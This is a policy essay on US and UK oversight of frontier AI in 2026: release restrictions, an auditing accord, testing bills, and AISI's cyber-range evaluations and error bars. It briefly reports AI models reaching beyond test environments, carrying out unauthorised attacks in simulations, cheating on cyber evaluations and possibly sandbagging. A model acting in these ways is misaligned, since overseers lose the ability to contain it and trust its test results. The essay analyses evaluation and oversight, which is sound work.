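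Officials cited security concerns and wanted time to test the model, but they published no evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* places the strongest version below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. But on the ExploitBench benchmark, it roughly matched Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too risky for general release, so officials had some reason to look closely at a model of similar strength that was days from a public launch.

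OpenAI received a request rather than an order, so it had no decision to appeal and no legal ground to challenge. It could have refused, but it complied and called its participation voluntary. It also wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, but the timing makes it reasonable.

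The limit lasted 13 days. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a wide launch on 7 July, after additional testing. The models went on general sale two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Outsiders don't know what changed, so they cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer. Most defenders got it two weeks late, while the 20 partners had a short head start. The delay did far less damage than the order against Anthropic because nobody yet depended on the model.

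### The request to pause cryptography research

The third intervention was aimed at research. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered that some of the cryptography in use online had weaknesses. Both companies told the government. Google made similar but lesser progress, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). None of the companies had broken encryption, VandeHei writes, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

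The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. Any further research would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported the request and attributed it to some intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

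The public evidence consists of a few sentences. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice that day, the NSA called the same discoveries a "significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The statements may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but they give a bank little help in deciding how much to spend on new encryption this year.

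Anthropic and OpenAI replied to the speculation in a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed the weaknesses but did not name any affected method of encryption. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a request or a pause, but they justified the research as a way to give defenders time and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This may be as close as the companies could come to objecting in public, because they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and an unpublished request leaves nothing to challenge in court.

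The warning was the most useful result for defenders. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Its guidance also listed several older methods to find and remove, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The companies say the new standards do not share the weaknesses, and they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A pause would protect defenders only until someone else found the same mathematics. It could also leave other weaknesses undiscovered until an attacker found them.

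### Is this licensing?

A licensing system normally requires every developer in a defined group to get permission before releasing a model, and punishes those who release without it. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step by the administration created such a system but argues that the steps together amount to one. The order against Anthropic literally imposed a licence requirement, but only on one company and after release. The delay of GPT-5.6 was closer to a requirement for advance permission, although OpenAI faced no stated penalty. The cryptography request concerned research, so it adds little to the argument about releases.

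Kessler came close to confirming the critics' case at the July hearing. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The scheme is hardly voluntary if an official responsible for export controls presents those controls as the alternative to following it.

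VandeHei goes further, reporting that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, officials regularly refuse models, which would be the best evidence yet for the critics. But he names no model, company or legal power. There is also some evidence that developers still make these decisions themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" hacking threshold. The company said that only trusted testers would at first receive the model's strongest hacking capabilities, and it presented the restriction as its own decision.

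The critics are therefore right that the government can stop a release and that developers have to plan for it, but there is no public evidence that every frontier model waits for approval. Calling the arrangement "licensing" overstates its procedural protections, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal against it.

### The case for acting fast

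The administration says it is balancing innovation against national security. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected further rules on frontier models. Officials can also point out that a bad jailbreak might spread within hours, while writing a regulation takes months. In June, the classified test was still weeks from completion, but the government already had the power to impose export controls. Mayer Brown notes that using that power in an emergency does not prevent the department from writing more precise rules later.

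The administration's critics accept much of this. The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls for the government to keep enough leverage to slow or halt a release, and Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe models. These critics object to how officials used the power. Anthropic wants a process set out in statute, while the Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

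Urgency can explain why Lutnick acted on a Friday evening without consulting other departments, but not why Anthropic still lacked a written account of the evidence days later, when its engineers were meeting officials almost daily to fix the problem. The urgency argument is even weaker for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had shown to the government before launch. Secrecy is easier to defend in the cryptography case, because attackers would know where to look if they learned even the name of a weakened method.

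Discretion also makes it hard to rule out bad motives. In February, the defence department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Allies of the administration deny that the feud influenced the export controls, but outsiders cannot check without published criteria. Mayer Brown suggests a partial remedy that would need no new law. Once the Commerce Department identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control that applies to every model with those features.

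## External auditors and the bills before the US Congress

Critics of the administration's actions in June wanted published rules and an outside check on the evidence. By early December 2026, two attempts to provide such a check were under way. Six American companies had promised the White House that they would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, and members of Congress had drafted three bills that would require outside testing. The auditors will start before any testing required by the bills, but the companies will decide most of what the auditors do.

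### The accord and the SI Force

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list the companies in *AISN #83* as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do, including any cybersecurity risks, and whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator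 assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other layers and receives the auditors' reports. The wording about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on 4 October to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

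The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Another vice chair, Emil Michael, got the job of setting up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

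The SI Force appears to have little legal authority of its own. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The force has sounded stricter, warning in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Some of its members have powers through their main jobs. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one might in principle face a case. But the FTC would have to show that the broken promise misled consumers, which could be difficult.

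### What the companies must do by 31 December

The force and the six companies met on 3 December and set the first dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

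The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards exist. They could use that time to point out weaknesses in the drafts, but an auditor that helps write a standard will later have to judge its own work.

Published accounts of the accord give no qualifications for an auditor, so a company could presumably choose an accounting firm, a cybersecurity assessor or a non-profit that tests models. The company hires the auditor and presumably pays it. The accounts mention no right to see particular records or to use a model without its safeguards, so the auditor's access will probably depend on the contract. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no stated duty to inform the SI Force or the public. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

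An auditor would examine cyber capability only indirectly. Because the controls must address cybersecurity risks, the auditor should check whether the company measures its models' hacking skills and keeps the models inside their test environments. The auditor does not have to measure those skills independently. If a company ran a hacking test every month and recorded the results properly, an auditor could truthfully report that this control works as designed, even if the test was too easy to show what the model can do.

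The December statement calls for controls that monitor models "around critical areas" so that they do not access systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Those areas have not yet been fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting.

### What makes an evaluator independent

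An evaluator may be independent of the developer but still depend on somebody else. It helps to ask who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, how much it can see, whether it can publish its findings, and what happens to it if it does careless work.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed how badly this arrangement can fail. Congress responded in 2002 by putting an independent committee of directors in charge of hiring the auditor and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. The accord has a similar committee but no inspectors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is a good one, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI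 assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors.

Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model that went through the NSA's test, hires an auditor for a year. The auditor knows it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The developer can also interview several firms and choose the one that seems least demanding. A regulator could remove both pressures by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

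CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does better on both counts because it is publicly funded and developers cannot replace it with a more lenient evaluator. But it answers to the administration. CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May testing agreements while the White House worked out its executive order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). A government evaluator may therefore be willing to criticise a developer but reluctant to embarrass the officials above it.

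How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it is testing. To measure how well Kestrel can hack, the evaluator needs a version that does not refuse requests, plenty of computing time and the tools a real attacker would use. To judge whether Kestrel could escape from a test, the evaluator needs to inspect network settings, read the logs of earlier failures and talk to the staff who run the tests. CAISI's newer agreements meet the need for hacking tests by providing models with few or no safeguards. A hired auditor might be better at judging the risk of escape, since a company may show internal records more readily to a contractor than to a government that might later restrict its model. But the company could also write a narrow contract that keeps the auditor away from unfavorable records.

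Neither kind of evaluator tells the public much. The hired auditor's report goes to the board, and officials have reportedly restricted what CAISI can publish. Either could release its overall conclusion and a list of what the developer refused to show it, which would inform the public without helping attackers.

If the victims of an attack could sue an auditor for negligently approving a model's controls, auditors would examine those controls more carefully. But too much liability might drive firms out of the business or lead them to write reports too cautious to be useful. People can rarely sue a government evaluator for a bad judgement, so Congress or an inspector general would have to hold it to account.

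### Three bills for compulsory testing

Three bills would replace the companies' promises with legal duties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and which requirements a model must meet before release.

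| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised text released in November, after the original bill of July |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
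| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | A licensing process that ends in approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block release | The Commerce Secretary can stop a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

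Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would work inside Kestrel's developer and test the model before the company's staff began using it, and again before customers did. The first test would cover the months of internal use, which a test just before release would miss. The Commerce Secretary could then block the release. If Kestrel later broke into another company's network without instructions, its developer would be liable for the damage.

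The MONITOR Act would send Kestrel to an independent verification organisation, and the developer could not release the model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would go further by requiring approval for every advanced model and writing that requirement into public law.

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would also examine Kestrel, but the model would not have to meet a binding federal safety standard. The government could still block the model's release if it considered the model dangerous. This would give officials more room to deal with new kinds of attack, but developers would know less in advance about what might stop a release.

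Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Its main drawback is that most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, regular testing might not begin until September 2028.

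### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from early June. On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that this version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

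The June draft applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company could still build a model that finds serious flaws. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require harm, so it could have covered a dangerous near miss. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which some state laws include.

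The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought this provision made it harmful on balance. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's November revision instead sets a federal floor, a minimum that states can exceed. The revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that build more powerful successors. The floor matters because California officials have proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

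Developers are also trying to influence the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A bill with that effect would be inconsistent with Anthropic's public position that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

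### Objections to outside testing

The most immediate objection is that too few people are qualified. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that six companies have four weeks to find auditors and that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A government evaluator faces the same shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that a compulsory test is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to run it, and CAISI's budget is small.

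Supporters of private auditors expect demand for audits to bring more auditors into the market. Andrew Freedman, who heads the group Fathom, argued in a release carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. But the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. Many security firms can check access logs and network settings, but far fewer people can tell whether a model could break into a well-defended network. It would make sense to hire private firms for the routine checks and concentrate the scarce experts in a public body.

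Evaluators could also leak what they learn. Each outsider with access to an unrestricted model gives a foreign intelligence service one more person to bribe or hack. The SAFE draft reduces this risk by having evaluators test the model on the developer's systems, so its parameters need not leave them. Evaluators would still know about unpatched flaws, but many of the developer's employees already do. A small, vetted team with logged access would probably add only a little to the risk of a leak.

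Testing can also delay tools that defenders need, as the government's limits on GPT-5.6 did. Evaluators inside a company could avoid much of the delay by starting tests during development. A licensing system is slower by design, since a backlog at the regulator would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. De Mooy proposes letting developers release a model if officials miss their deadline for the classified test. The same rule would help limit licensing delays, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the regulator had too few staff, so the regulator would need enough funding to meet its deadlines.

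The hardest problem to fix is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. A hired auditor wants to keep its client, and a government evaluator who works with a developer's staff every day may hope for a job there. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Companies would then write the standards and pay the auditors who check compliance with them.

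FINRA, an industry body that supervises American stockbrokers, is a precedent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency Clayton used to chair, oversees FINRA, approves its rules and can punish brokers itself. An AI body would have no comparable regulator above it unless Congress created one. Waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer, regular changes of auditor and published reports would all reduce the danger of capture, but the accord, as reported, requires none of them.

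### Prospects in the new Congress

None of the three bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a factor in their decision.

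Those majorities are not enough to pass a law without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, could veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act could hurt its chances more than its stronger provisions help. SAFE has at least one Republican sponsor, Maloy.

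Some Republicans support stronger powers. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were also working on a bill, though in early October they seemed far from a deal. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Such a law could attract more Republicans than SAFE, but it would need rules on who chooses the auditors and what they can see. Without those rules, it would only make the companies' current discretion permanent.

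## The United Kingdom's government testing institute

Britain has had a public testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for three years. Unlike the regulators proposed in the American bills, AISI cannot block a model's release. It has published detailed results for leading American models, while CAISI's public evaluations mostly cover Chinese ones. AISI's evaluations are therefore the best public guide to how hacking tests work and how far a government can rely on them.

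Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, according to the institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a research organisation and appears to have no statutory powers of its own. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, Shepparton News reported, so a company could presumably refuse access, or release a model regardless of the test results. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, but hoped to help the industry agree on practices that could later become formal standards.

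AISI is independent of the developers, but it needs their goodwill to see a model before release or to run one without its safeguards. That could make it reluctant to publish bad news. Its record is somewhat reassuring. In September, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The problem does not arise with open-weight models, which anyone can test.

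### Puzzles, exploits and whole networks

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a piece of data in a deliberately flawed system and the model passes if it retrieves the data. AISI has four levels of these challenges, from technical non-expert to expert. They cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The challenges are easy to mark, but each one tests a skill in isolation.

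AISI also uses such tasks to track progress over time. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest, then calculated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this "time horizon" was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from a little under threefold to almost sixfold.

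Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and the tasks were too easy to measure their abilities properly. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Exploit development starts from a flaw that somebody has already found. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write working exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets credit for partial progress, such as reaching the flawed code, then crashing the program, then reading and changing its memory. In the final stage, arbitrary code execution, the model runs code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*,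 the benchmark grades 16 capabilities along the way.

ExploitBench supplies the flaws, so a good score does not show that a model can find them. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure the whole sequence, using 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and then repair the code. Tests written by the software's developers check whether the repair broke anything else. The models tested were good at repairing flaws but much weaker at finding and triggering them. A government that tested only exploit writing would miss that difference and would learn little about how useful a model is to defenders.

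A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a complete attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a small company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model begins with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in from outside. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

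### How the conditions change the score

A language model only produces text. To test it, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. A better scaffold can improve the same model's performance. AISI's time-horizon tests use a simple scaffold, which the institute says lowers the scores. The simple scaffold makes models from different years easier to compare, but a determined attacker would use better tools.

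Computing budget has a similar effect. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million per task when it calculates time horizons and up to 100 million for an attempt on a range. Under the smaller limit, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed it. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", so its result even under the larger limit probably understates what it can do.

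The number of attempts matters because models often succeed on one run and fail on the next. A model with a 30% chance of completing an attack on each attempt has about a 3% chance (0.7 to the tenth power) of failing ten times in a row, so ten attempts will almost certainly include a success. A model with a 10% chance would still succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. An average success rate can therefore make a model look safer than it would be if an attacker could keep trying. This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that nobody at the target reacts to the failures. The lack of any reaction is the least realistic feature of the ranges.

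"The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for triggering an alarm. Its designers built in a route to the end. Real companies vary, but many would notice an intruder trying one method after another. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which somebody had already given it access. The scores understate the threat of real attacks because the tests use limited budgets and simple scaffolds, but they also overstate it because nobody is defending the network. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

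Models can also pass a test in a way its designers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to review what the model did as well as count its successes.

### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April solved 73% of the expert puzzles, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. On "The Last Ones" it completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower".

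Anthropic later supplied a newer version of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and it finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. A regulator that approved the model in April could have found a stronger version under the same name a month later.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest so far is "Zero Energy", a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Specialists had reviewed its design for weaknesses, so the model had to find a route the builders had not intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported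 that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra finished 11, because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be harder to misuse. Models have still improved greatly since April. In the spring, the strongest model beat AISI's best range, a weakly defended network, less than a third of the time. By December, a better-protected range no longer challenged OpenAI's newest models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC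 responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

AISI has so far published "Zero Energy" results only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models too. Until it does, the results cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead. The range also cannot distinguish between models that solve it every time, so AISI will soon need another.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when Moonshot could in principle still have withheld the parameters. The institutes used two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", because the way the model was hosted ruled out the full set. They compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight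 model in June, and with a group of leading American models.

The institutes disabled the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of capability, but it understates how much more freely an ordinary user could have hacked with Kimi K3 than with the public versions of the American models.

The American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models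 had completed it six and seven times.

The institutes also placed the models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. An extra 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. Kimi K3's score has an unusually wide error bar because it rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of skill.

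### Reading the error bars

An error bar usually shows a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For "The Last Ones", the true value is the share of attempts a model would complete if testers could run it an unlimited number of times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that share. The intervals in this table come from applying the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard formula for small samples, to the published counts.

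| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best closed model in the Kimi K3 comparison | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true rate of completing the attack anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. Its interval overlaps with those of much stronger models, but overlap does not prove that two models are equal. If Kimi K3 and a model with six completions had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers commonly want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference real. Against the model with seven completions,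 the figure is 2%, so one extra success in ten attempts is enough to change the conclusion.

The count of completed attacks is therefore only moderate evidence that Kimi K3 is behind. The results for arbitrary code execution are much clearer. Zero successes on 41 flaws gives an interval of 0% to 9%, while 20 successes gives roughly 33% to 65%. These ranges are far apart, so the institutes were right to call the gap significant.

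Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. With 41 tasks, the margin of error could be as large as ±14 percentage points for Kimi K3's 32% and ±13 points for GLM-5.2's 24%. The real margins are probably smaller, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and both models were tested on the same flaws. Still, the eight-point gap could be luck. Kimi K3's better average on "The Last Ones" makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

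Suppose a government restricts any model that can complete "The Last Ones" in at least a quarter of attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, but a model with a true rate of exactly 25% would succeed in no more than one out of ten about 24% of the time. If officials required proof that a model was below the threshold, they would have to restrict Kimi K3, because its interval extends to 45%. If they required proof that a model was above the threshold, they could not restrict the April version of Mythos Preview, because its interval starts at 7%. The rule needs to state which proof is required, and the same applies to the NSA's classified threshold.

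More attempts would narrow the interval. Ten completions in 100 attempts would give about 5% to 18%, entirely below the line. That many attempts on a range are expensive, but testers need them only for models close to a threshold. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

Running more attempts narrows the interval but does not fix a badly designed test. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a token limit that is too low or a range that is too easy.

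### What a test can establish

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a successful test a lower bound on capability, since the model can do at least what it did in the test. Kimi K3's one complete attack is enough to establish that it can take over a small, weakly defended network when someone directs it to and gives it access, even if the interval around its success rate is wide.

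A failure is harder to interpret than a success. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", but AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems. The warning was sensible, as the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. A model may also fail because the testers gave it too few tokens or a poor scaffold, or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. AISI has tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Testers can make each of these explanations less likely, but they cannot rule them out because they cannot run every possible test.

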